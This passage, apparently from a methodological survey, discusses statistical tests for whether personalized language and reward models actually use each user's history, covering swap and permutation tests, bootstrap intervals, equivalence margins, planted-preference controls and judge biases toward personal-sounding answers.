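Some of the closest donors do not fit this scheme. The assignment that maximizes total similarity is a single permutation, not a random draw, and a composite history belongs to no user who could take part in an exchange. A sign-flip test is an alternative. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check whether reward models lose confidence when someone adds typos to a prompt or reformats an answer. The test computes the change for each item, then randomly flips the signs of the changes many times to see how large an average arises by chance. For a composite, the evaluator would flip the sign of each user's own-minus-composite difference. This assumes that the two histories are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but a composite drawn from nearly six people may lower the score just because it is incoherent.

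### Why derangements do not give a valid p-value

The earlier swap tests used derangements, in which no user keeps their own history. Derangements are the right choice for estimating the gap because an ordinary shuffle leaves one user, on average, with their own history, which moves the baseline toward the true score. In the example, all 24 assignments average 0.656, so the gap measured against them is 0.081 instead of 0.108. Averaging over all shuffles multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of users, so the difference hardly matters with 323 users.

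A p-value computed only from derangements can be too small. The example has nine derangements, and the true assignment beats them all, so adding one to the numerator and denominator gives p = 1/10. A valid test would give a p-value that low at most 10% of the time under the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis holds and any of the 24 assignments could equally well have been the true one. Three of them (those scoring 0.7375, 0.7125 and 0.7000) beat every assignment that differs from them for all four users, so the false-positive rate is 3/24, or 12.5%. The second-highest-scoring assignment is among the three because Marta and David have the same histories in it as in the highest-scoring one, so the test never compares the two.

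*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case, also with four items, in which p = 1/3 comes up half the time. The usual requirement is that the permutations form a group, so that applying any two in succession gives another permutation in the set. Derangements don't meet this requirement, because a second exchange can return a history to its owner. The error is probably small with hundreds of users, but restricted sets have misled researchers before. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) describes "balanced" permutations, in which each new group takes half its members from each original group. Several published studies used these permutations, which give too many false positives.

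Ramdas and colleagues also give a fix that works for any set of permutations. The evaluator draws one extra permutation σ₀ from the set and undoes it before applying each of the others, so the comparison scores are T(σₘ ∘ σ₀⁻¹). *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a similar guarantee from a more general result. But the combined permutations can give some users their own histories back, which derangements are meant to prevent. It is simpler to estimate the gap with derangements and compute the p-value from ordinary shuffles of the same table.

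### When histories and requests are related

Machine-learning researchers have long shuffled inputs to measure how much a model depends on them, and they encountered the topic problem years ago. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) shows that the ordinary shuffle tests the null hypothesis that the shuffled input, X, is independent of both the outcome, Y, and the other inputs, Z. The test can therefore reject this hypothesis merely because X is related to Z, even if X adds nothing to the prediction of Y. In the paper's simulations, the shuffle greatly overstated the importance of inputs that were correlated with influential ones.

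For a personalized model, X is the history, Z is the request and Y is the correct answer. An unrestricted shuffle gives a correct p-value for the hypothesis that people's reading histories are unrelated to what they ask about, but nobody believes that hypothesis.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain that shuffling creates combinations of inputs absent from the training data, where a model's predictions may be little more than guesses. If a medical model uses sex and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling pregnancy makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted well where it had training data. Where shuffling created combinations outside that data, its predictions began to depend on x₂, so an irrelevant input looked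 important. Attaching a business reader's history to a question about football creates the same kind of combination. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the warning and propose further alternatives.

One remedy is to train another model without the input, such as the trained no-history model. Retraining can change the conclusion considerably. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after they retrained the model on shuffled temperatures, probably because other inputs carried much of the same information.

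Strobl and colleagues shuffle X only among cases with similar Z, which tests whether X is independent of Y given Z and needs no retraining. Histories can be shuffled the same way within topic strata. In their simulations, this method reduced the overstatement but did not eliminate it, partly because the forest had already favoured the correlated inputs when it was built.

The conditional randomization test, introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016), extends the idea to cases where no two users match closely. Instead of exchanging real values, the evaluator generates new ones:

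1. Model the distribution of histories given everything to be held fixed, such as the request, the mix of topics, the length and the rating level.
2. Draw a new history for each user from that distribution, without using the answers to the test requests.
3. Recompute the average score, repeat B times, and calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + B) as before.

*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes the method as assuming as much as possible about the inputs and as little as possible about how the outcome depends on them. This suits text poorly, because nobody knows the distribution of reading histories given a set of topics. If the generated histories are blander or less coherent than real ones, the model may do worse with them for that reason alone. Romanova and colleagues built composites by choosing each article at random from the five best candidates,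 but they selected articles for closeness to one user's average, which isn't the same as sampling the histories such a reader might have had. Repeated composites show how much the gap depends on how the composites are built, but they don't provide a valid p-value.

### Intervals for users, seeds and donors

Evaluators usually use a bootstrap to show how large the gap is and how precisely the test measured it, since a p-value shows neither. They draw 323 users from the original 323 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, keep every request of each chosen user, and recompute the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed gaps form the 95% confidence interval.

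Resampling should be by user, because Marta's five requests all depend on the same history and so are not independent. If the score differences within a user have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the value calculated by ignoring the correlation, and the interval should be about a third wider.

Training adds another source of variation, since the same recipe gives a slightly different model with each random seed. Romanova and colleagues drew seeds with replacement and then users within each drawn seed. Three seeds allow only ten possible combinations, too few to represent training variation well, so they also calculated a t-interval from the three seed-level gaps alone.

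| Own history compared with | Gap for each seed (points) | t-interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 10.72, 8.85, 10.78 | 7.4 to 12.8 | 8.0 to 12.3 |
| Similar user's history | 4.24, 2.37, 4.11 | 1.0 to 6.2 | 2.1 to 5.2 |
| Composite with matching categories | 1.31, 0.37, 1.06 | −0.3 to 2.1 | 0.1 to 1.8 |

For the similar users, the three gaps average 3.57 with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the standard error is 1.04/√3 = 0.60. The t-distribution multiplier for three values is 4.30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.57 ± 2.59. Two more seeds would lower the multiplier to 2.78.

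The two intervals also cover different sources of variation. The t-interval treats the 323 users as fixed and measures how much the result would vary if someone retrained the model. Zheng and colleagues' significance tests, based on five seeds, do the same. Their significance stars therefore give little evidence about whether a result would hold for a new sample of users, although this matters less with tens of thousands of users than with 323.

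The choice of donors also adds noise. On one dataset, Zheng and colleagues compared their usual five shuffles with twenty and found that the average gap moved by at most 0.11 points. They concluded that five were enough, which is true for the gaps above one point. But single shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.38 points, so one shuffle could easily have given a gap of zero for the free table of weights, whose gap was under 0.2 points. Five shuffles are also too few for a permutation p-value, which could not fall below 1/6.

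Resampling users along with their donors gives an interval that reflects some of the random variation in who received whose history, but not choices that affect everyone, such as how the evaluator builds composites. Romanova and colleagues repeated the construction three times for each seed. The averages for the three constructions had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for the seeds. With both sources of variation included, the gap was 1.4 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.1.

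### Several tests at once

Zheng and colleagues tested utility gaps for six heads on three datasets with three measures, 54 tests in all. At a threshold of 5%, we would expect two or three significant results even if no head differed from the global weight. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Zheng and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to a chosen level α. The evaluator sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/L, and declares the first k results significant.

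In an invented example, six heads have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. The procedure's limits are 0.0083, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.05, so the first four pass. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0083 for every test, so only the first passes. Zheng and colleagues applied the procedure to the six heads separately for each dataset and measure, so it does not correct for testing across the nine combinations of dataset and measure.

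Corrections for multiple tests also require enough shuffles. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so no result can meet a limit of 0.0083. Reporting b/B hides this problem and makes it worse, because b/B can be zero, which meets any limit. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction would remove them.

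### Who benefits

An average gap of ten points could mean that everyone gains a little or that a few people gain a lot. With about five requests per user, the gaps for individual users are mostly noise, so they can't reliably show which is true.

Suppose every user benefits equally. On each request, there is a 20% chance that the model is right only with the user's own history, a 10% chance that it is right only with the donor's, and a 70% chance that the result is the same with both, so the true gap is 10 points for everyone. The variance for one request is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.29, so the standard error over five requests is √(0.29/5) = 0.24, or 24 points. With five requests each, about 49% of users will seem to benefit, 31% will show no difference and 19% will seem to be harmed. Detecting a 10-point benefit for one user with 80% probability would take about 230 requests from that user.

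Romanova and colleagues checked their own data for this problem by computing the Gini coefficient of the size of each user's gap. The coefficient is 0 if all the gaps are equally large and approaches 1 if one user accounts for the whole total. It was 0.761, and the top tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total. These figures may not mean that personalization helps only a small minority, because the coefficient can be well above 0 even when everyone benefits equally. In the example above, it would be about 0.46, and it rises further when the two histories more often lead to the same result.

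A fair comparison therefore uses data in which all users have the same true effect. To simulate this, the researchers pooled the pairs of outcomes from all the requests, then gave each user as many randomly drawn pairs as that user had requests. Over 2,000 repetitions, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.758, almost identical to the observed 0.761. In a second simulation with no effect at all, made by randomly swapping the two outcomes within each request, it averaged 0.791. The small number of requests is enough to explain the apparent minority.

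The gap may still differ between users. The standard deviation of the per-user gaps was 0.323, compared with 0.294 when simulated with equal effects for all users. It exceeded the simulated value in all six runs (three seeds for each of two model sizes), but the difference was significant in only three, even before any correction. Even if the variation is real, it doesn't show which users benefit.

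Comparing whole groups is more feasible. The random-donor gap was 12.8 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 10.1 for the larger one. To test whether the per-user gaps differed, the researchers randomly exchanged the two models' labels within each user, which gave a combined p-value of 0.0015. A textbook formula for comparing distributions had suggested no difference, but it does not suit data with few distinct values and the same users in both groups.

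### When the gap is not significant

For unseen users, the 0.65-point advantage of their own history over a similar user's was not significant, but the true advantage may not be zero. The interval of −1.1 to 2.2 implies a standard error of about 0.84 points. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.4 points here, so this test would probably have missed a real advantage of one point. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point advantage would require roughly 1,800 users instead of 323, assuming the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users.

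To argue that a gap is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and conclude that the histories are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5% each. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the user's own history brings a worthwhile benefit, they can just check whether the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

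The approximate 90% intervals below come from the published 95% intervals for unseen users, assuming a normal distribution.

| Compared with | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Margin of 1.5 | Margin of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar user's history | 0.65 | −0.7 to 2.0 | Inconclusive | Equivalent |
| Composite | 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.3 | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Composite with matching categories | −0.4 | −1.2 to 0.4 | Equivalent | Equivalent |

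The first row shows why the equivalence margin must be set before anyone sees the data, because someone who has already seen the interval can choose a margin that gives the verdict they want. Romanova and colleagues set no margin and say that their intervals are not an equivalence test, partly because the same users appear in several of the units they resampled. Even a valid finding of equivalence would apply only to the kind of donor tested.

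Zang and colleagues use a margin, but in a way that makes models more likely to pass in small studies. They declare a reward model unsuitable only if its loss of confidence is both statistically significant and larger than the margin, so almost any model would pass a test with too few items. In one experiment they also set the margin to the largest effect among the models whose results were not significant. That margin depends on the sample size, because larger effects can be non-significant in a smaller sample. A margin for a personalized model should instead be based on how the model will be used, for example the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify storing people's histories.

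## Testing personalized reward models, with a planted preference as a positive control

Some personalized systems fit a reward model to each user's past choices and use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. The user context is then a short list of weights. An evaluator can swap the weights between users, set their personal part to zero, or plant an artificial preference in the data and check whether the weights reflect it.

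### From choices to a reward for each user

The training data are pairwise choices. Marta, the football reader, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts the rewards of the two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that she picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so Marta's generosity as a rater cancels out. Topic also matters less than it did in the news-categorization experiment, because both answers address the same prompt.

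A standard reward model fits a single r to everyone's choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed a cheap way to fit one for each user. A frozen reward model turns a prompt x and a response y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. The method then learns K directions in this space, the columns of a matrix V, which all users share. Each user u gets only K weights, w_u:

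r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

For a new user, the method keeps V fixed and fits the weights to a few of that person's choices. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* drops both restrictions and splits the weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Multiplying w̄ by V gives the population direction. Separate penalties on the sizes of w̄ and δ_u discourage overfitting.

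Suppose the shared directions are tactical detail and brevity. Summary A scores 2 higher than summary B on detail and 1 lower on brevity.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity | A's lead in reward | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Marta | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Ben | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

Marta's personal part is +0.6 on detail and −0.5 on brevity. If she picks A, her weights predict that choice, but Ben's and the population's do not.

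### Own, other-user and global directions

The test has four steps:

1. Hold out some of each user's choices, keeping all the choices from one conversation turn together so that the same response never appears in both training and test data.
2. Fit the model to the remaining choices.
3. Predict each user's held-out choices with that user's own direction, with a randomly chosen other user's, and with one global direction fitted to everybody.
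4. Set every δ_u to zero and predict the choices again.

The swap gap is own accuracy minus other-user accuracy. The utility gap is own accuracy minus global accuracy, provided no other non-personalized model beats the global direction. Step 4 is like masking a user's history, because it leaves only the population part. That part was learned alongside the personal parts, so it may be weaker than a direction fitted alone, which would make the personal parts look more useful than they are.

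Doubling all of Marta's weights would make the model more confident about her choices without changing which answer gets the higher reward, so this test can't detect a personal part that only reflects how firm someone's preferences are.

### The result on real users

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) was tested on 200 users from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per user, and on 1,029 users from PRISM. On both datasets, a user's own direction predicted held-out choices about as well as another user's, so the swap gap was approximately zero. On synthetic users with planted preferences, the gap was about 40 percentage points.

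On Community Alignment, RBD's accuracy was about 67%, three percentage points higher than that of the pretrained reward model it started from. Setting the personal parts to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across runs. The entire gain therefore came from the population direction, which captures what participants in this dataset generally like. A developer who compared the full model only with the pretrained one could easily have attributed the gain to the personal weights.

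The penalty on δ_u might have suppressed real differences between users, but removing it had no effect (−0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0024). There was also no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

The researchers also fitted the model to 140 users, froze V and w̄, and learned a personal part for each of 60 new users.

| Choices from each new user | Population direction | With a personal part | Difference (standard deviation) |
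|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 (0.013) |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 (0.010) |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 (0.004) |
| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 (0.003) |

Adapting to a new user was never more accurate than using the population direction. But a personal part fitted to a few choices also fits noise, which lowers accuracy, so new users could have had real preferences that were too weak to offset that loss. The method could also only represent differences among new users along the directions in V, which it had learned from people whose personal parts added nothing.

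The PRISM result is less informative, partly because the researchers ran the zeroing and new-user tests only on Community Alignment. PRISM has a median of 15 held-out pairs per user, so the standard error of a typical user's accuracy is about 13 points, which is far too large to tell who benefits. The average over all 15,754 held-out pairs is precise to roughly 0.4 points. A more serious problem is that PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user as the Community Alignment sample, and a direction fitted to so few choices may be mostly noise even if the person's tastes are consistent.

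### What the planted preferences prove

The researchers planted preferences in two ways to check that the method could find differences between users if there were any.

First, they created 60 synthetic users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All of them judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each had judged only responses written for them, a single global direction could have learned to recognize which response was written for the user, and would have predicted everyone's choices without any personalization. These are the results for one split of the data:

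| Direction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 0.480 |
| Global | 0.522 |
| Another synthetic user's | 0.577 |
| User's own, as fitted | 0.911 |
| User's own, as planted | 1.000 |

The swap gap was 33 points on this split and averaged about 40 over four splits. However, the 60 users behaved almost like two groups with opposite tastes. RBD scored 0.890 with one shared direction (K = 1), where users can differ only in the sign and size of a single weight. LoRe scored 0.509 with one direction because its weights can't be negative, so it can't reverse the direction for some users. The control shows that RBD can separate two opposed groups, but it is a weaker test of whether RBD could detect 60 distinct tastes.

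The second control used PRISM's real response pairs, 15 per user. The researchers chose a direction in the embedding space and removed the part of each pair's embedding difference that lay along it. They then added a fixed amount in that direction for one group of users and subtracted it for the other. The strength of this planted preference is measured relative to the median length of the differences.

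| Planted strength | RBD | User's own direction | Global direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.573 |
| 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.877 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.532 |

RBD's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, while the global direction's accuracy did not improve because the two groups cancelled each other out. The results were nearly the same when the planted preference was for confident or fluent writing instead of a random direction. This shows that the code works and that 15 pairs per user are enough to find a preference of this kind.

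They may not be enough to find a subtler one. If the differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference would have only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A planted strength of 0.5 is 32 times that. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so this is a rough guide, but even the weaker planted preference was probably very large. It was also easy to detect, so the experiment doesn't show where detection begins to fail. Zheng and colleagues could see this in their recommenders because they tried four strengths.

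Both controls also planted preferences that are simple directions in the frozen embedding, the form RBD is designed to detect. A real preference may take another form, or the pretrained model may have discarded the relevant information because it was trained to predict what people like on average. Neither control could reveal such a problem. A stricter control would define the preference from the text itself, for example by the share of adverbs, and weaken it step by step until the method no longer detected it. The researchers acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences could remain in both datasets.

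### Studies that report gains

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take the problem of lost information seriously. Its simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, including its length and its share of adverbs. The researchers trained all 2 billion parameters of a model to find features that explained disagreements between users, then fitted weights for 500 new users. The model predicted about 71% of these users' choices after ten examples per user and 79% after ninety. With ten examples per user, fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, which was not trained to distinguish between users, was no better than not adapting. RBD also fits its weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, but with far more data per user.

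Barreto and colleagues compared their model with a global one, but their main experiments have no other-user control. The missing control matters less with simulated users, because the researchers know that the users disagree. They could also vary how much the users disagree by changing the probability that a user likes each property. As users became more alike, the global model improved and the personalized model's advantage shrank, as it should if that advantage comes from individual differences. They had no individual people to test on, so for a more realistic trial they used eight or ten existing reward models as users and kept only examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. Their method matched or beat the global model in most cases.

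Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on real people and reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, against 62.5% for one global model, but a preprocessing fault inflated LoRe's published results. One warning sign was equally high accuracy for new users, who each provided fewer than four choices to learn from. So few choices give very little information about a person's taste, which suggests that the gain was common to everyone. An other-user control could have tested this directly, but the main experiments had none. When RBD's developers ran LoRe on corrected Community Alignment data, it scored 3.2 points below the pretrained reward model.

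*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also combines shared rewards with personal weights. The method clearly beat a global reward model on simulated users and on PRISM prompts, for which language models playing the participants made new choices. In a separate study, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices, from which the system learned their weights. They then compared 15 personalized answers with GPT-4o's default ones and preferred the personalized answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%).

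This is good evidence that people liked the adapted answers, but the volunteers didn't see answers adapted to the average user or to someone else. If most of them wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, the system could have learned that from each person separately and won just as often. Shenfeld and colleagues could have distinguished such a shared preference from individual ones by replacing some of the default answers with ones written for another volunteer.

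In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. Each user gets a learned vector made of a generic part and a personal offset, much like w̄ and δ_u. As a positive control, they relabelled pairs of summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer one and three the shorter. Their model predicted 91% of these ten annotators' choices, against 59% for the same training without personalization. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, personalization raised accuracy from 25% to 94%. On annotators it had not seen, the model scored 55%, the same as the non-personalized model, as expected when no offset is available.

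On PRISM, GPT-4o compared the personalized model's answers with those of a non-personalized model that also received each user's written profile. The personalized versions won 62–66% of 76 comparisons. The baseline is demanding, but the sample is small, and ties counted as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 users were new and had no personal offset, so any gain on their prompts must have come from the shared parts of the model. In a later test on 70 users, the personalized versions won 65%. Li and colleagues could swap offsets between known users without retraining, but their main results don't include such a test.

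*Personalized RewardBench* tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without a written list of what each user wanted from the answer. The model chose correctly 98–99% of the time with the list and 72–76% without it. This works as a positive control for the benchmark because it shows that the right answers can be worked out from the users' wishes. The result is less surprising given that a language model wrote one response in each pair to satisfy the list and the other to avoid it. Human raters also scored the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for general quality on a five-point scale, so the responses in a pair differ in more than how well they suit the user.

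A real system has to infer these wishes from the user's past questions, and the results in that setting are mixed. Adding a description of the user helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. For some methods, the version without the description still received other profile information, so not every comparison was against a model with no user context. The reported results do not include a test with another user's profile, which would be easy to run.

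### Simulating users who do not differ

A planted preference shows whether a method can find individual differences. The opposite check simulates a population with no such differences and tests whether the method finds them anyway. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* for a system that chooses which push notification to send each customer of an online marketplace. The system is a contextual bandit, a program that learns from feedback which option suits which user.

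In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the notifications had success rates evenly spaced between 17% and 23%, and the customer's characteristics had no effect, so the best policy was to send everybody the same notification. With five notifications, the personalized policy still beat random choice by 11.6%. Always sending the best one would have beaten random choice by 15%, since 23% is 15% more than the average of 20%. The personalized policy had only learned which notifications were generally good, and it had no advantage over the best fixed choice.

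They also ran a version in which each customer had a favourite notification, with a success rate of 40% against 15% for the others. They estimated that personalization could improve on the best fixed choice by 72% with three notifications and by 143% with twenty. They call these gains percentage points, but the gains must be relative, because no success rate exceeds 40%. The true values follow from the set-up. With three notifications, any fixed choice succeeds (40 + 15 + 15)/3 = 23.3% of the time, so a perfect personal choice is 71% better. With twenty, it is 146% better. The estimates are close to these values. Without individual differences, the estimates were near zero or slightly negative.

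The simulation showed two other ways to find personalization where there is none. In 31% of the runs with five notifications, the notification that looked best in the training data was not the best in the test data. A developer who used it as the fixed baseline would have compared the personalized policy with the wrong notification. A method that relied only on a model's predicted success rates also estimated a gain of up to 32% with twenty notifications, although the true gain was zero. Picking the highest of twenty noisy predictions for each customer tends to select the most overestimated one. The estimator that gave the accurate results corrects the predictions with customers' observed outcomes. The near-zero result also held in simulated data from the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public toolkit for testing such systems.

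The same check would suit personalized reward models. An evaluator could generate choices from the population direction alone, with the same number of users and pairs as in the real data, and rerun the whole analysis. The evaluator could also keep the real choices but randomly reassign them among users before fitting, so that each "user" becomes a mixture of many people. Relabelling whole users would not work, because the model would fit the same weights under the new labels.

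This would make RBD's results for new users easier to interpret. Adapting to 50 choices from each user lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, but noise should cause some loss even if everyone has the same taste. If accuracy fell by clearly more than 0.5 points for the simulated users, the real choices would probably contain some personal information, though too little to make adaptation worthwhile.

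## Testing open-ended responses scored by a judge

The tests of reward models compare predictions with choices people made. When Marta, the football reader, asks her app why her team lost, no recorded choice shows which answer would have suited her, so a judge usually scores the answer.

The judge may rate an answer highly for reasons unrelated to Marta. A clear and thorough answer would probably score well for any user. An answer that mentions "your passion for the game" sounds personal even if the model knows nothing about her. One way to check for this is to give the model a donor's history instead of Marta's. The rating should then fall if it depends on her history. Another is to use a sham treatment, which produces the personal tone without any information about the user.

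### Sham personalization

In *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters answered each of 100 prompts three times: with no special instruction, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. A model with 0.8 billion parameters also answered each prompt. Neither model received any information about a user.

A judge then rated every answer for general quality. It also rated personalization separately with no description of a user, with a randomly drawn list of traits, and with a description of an invented person.

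| Response | General quality | Personalization, no user described | Personalization, list of traits | Personalization, invented person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Large model, told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Small model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

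In their introduction, Spohn and colleagues highlight the last column, where the sham answers scored 1.78 and the generic ones 0.81. But an average of 0.81 should be impossible if the ratings run from 1 to 10, as they supposedly do. The judge may have given some zeros, or the analysis may have counted unreadable ratings as zero, but the paper doesn't include an explanation. The sham raised the rating in all three columns, so the direction of the effect is believable. The claim that it more than doubled the rating in the last column means little until someone explains the scale.

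The jump from 1.90 to 8.89 is much larger, but with no user described, the judge could only rate how personal the text sounded, so the jump isn't exactly a mistake on its part. When the judge had a list of the user's traits, the sham's advantage shrank to 0.61 points, and the warm answers scored slightly higher than the sham ones. Describing the user to the judge therefore removed most of the bias.

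The table also shows that the judge had a separate bias toward general quality. The small model's personalization ratings were 16–30% lower than the large model's, although neither model had any information about the user. This bias can't explain the sham's success, because the judge considered the sham answers worse in general than the ordinary ones.

### Details that the user never gave

Models also produce personal-sounding text without a sham instruction. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for six kinds of personalized text. Their benchmark, MirageBench, splits each response into separate claims about the user, 143,616 in all, and a judge sorts them into four classes:

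- Grounded claims restate one of the facts.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotyped claims rely on what people in the user's job or group are supposedly like.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the facts.

Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. A claim in either class counts even if it happens to be true of the invented user, because the model had no way of knowing it. Over-inferred claims made up 35% to 49% of each model's total, with an average of 41.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task:

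| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotyped | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| What stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% |

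These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because some of the tasks are almost impossible to do without inventing details, such as describing a stranger's home from three facts about their job and hobbies. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the facts, the same judge found fault with only 0.7–4.6% of the claims. The models can evidently stay close to the evidence, but they often don't when the task calls for vivid detail.

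An evaluator can use the same method on any personalized response by tracing each claim about the user to the user context and giving no credit for claims without a source. The judge and one human annotator agreed on over-inference for 95% of 400 claims. A model is less reliable at checking its own text. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as over-inferred, while the independent judge classed 48.7% of them that way, the highest rate among the 12 models.

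Tracing claims does not work for style. Marta's app may give her a short, blunt answer that contains no claims about her, and the question is then whether she likes such answers.

### Linking traits to styles at random

Spohn and colleagues built the Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark to test personalization of style. Its simulated users show their traits in how they write their requests, for example enthusiastically or anxiously. A hidden random rule determines which style of answer users with each trait prefer, so enthusiastic writers might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next.

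Each user u has a list of traits a_u. An entry is +1 if the user shows the trait, −1 if they show its opposite, and 0 if it doesn't apply. A matrix C, drawn at random for each run, turns these traits into preferences for styles:

p_u = C a_u

The judge never rates personalization as a whole. It gives each response y a score Jⱼ(y) for how strongly the response shows style j, such as how persuasive it is. The reward adds up these scores, weighted by the user's preferences:

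r = Σⱼ p_uⱼ Jⱼ(y) = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ a_uᵢ Jⱼ(y)

By the theorem, a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of exactly zero, whatever the judge's biases. This holds if every entry of C averages zero across runs and C is independent of the user's traits, the request and the response.

The proof takes one line. Since C is independent of everything else in the sum, the average of each term splits into a product:

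E[Cⱼᵢ a_uᵢ Jⱼ(y)] = E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[a_uᵢ Jⱼ(y)] = 0 × E[a_uᵢ Jⱼ(y)] = 0

A judge that finds every response persuasive makes the second factor larger, but the product is still zero.

In a hypothetical example, there is one trait, enthusiastic (+1) or dry (−1), and one style, persuasive. C is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A non-personalized model's answers score 7 for persuasiveness when the request is enthusiastic and 5 when it is dry, because the tone of a request carries over into the answer. If a personalized model has learned the rule, its answers score 8 for users who like persuasion and 3 for users who don't.

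| Model | Hidden rule | Reward from enthusiastic user | Reward from dry user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized | C = +1 | +7 | −5 | +1 |
| Non-personalized | C = −1 | −7 | +5 | −1 |
| Personalized | C = +1 | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Personalized | C = −1 | −3 | +8 | +2.5 |

The non-personalized model averages zero over the two rules, and the personalized one averages 2.5. If a biased judge added a point to every score, all four averages would stay the same.

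Under the first rule alone, however, the non-personalized model gets +1 without any information about its users. The theorem guarantees zero only on average over many random mappings, so a single run is weak evidence. Spohn and colleagues averaged over ten mappings and compared each personalized response with a non-personalized one under the same mapping, which removes much of the chance variation. One could also run every mapping C with its opposite, −C, so that the same non-personalized responses get exactly opposite rewards, which cancel.

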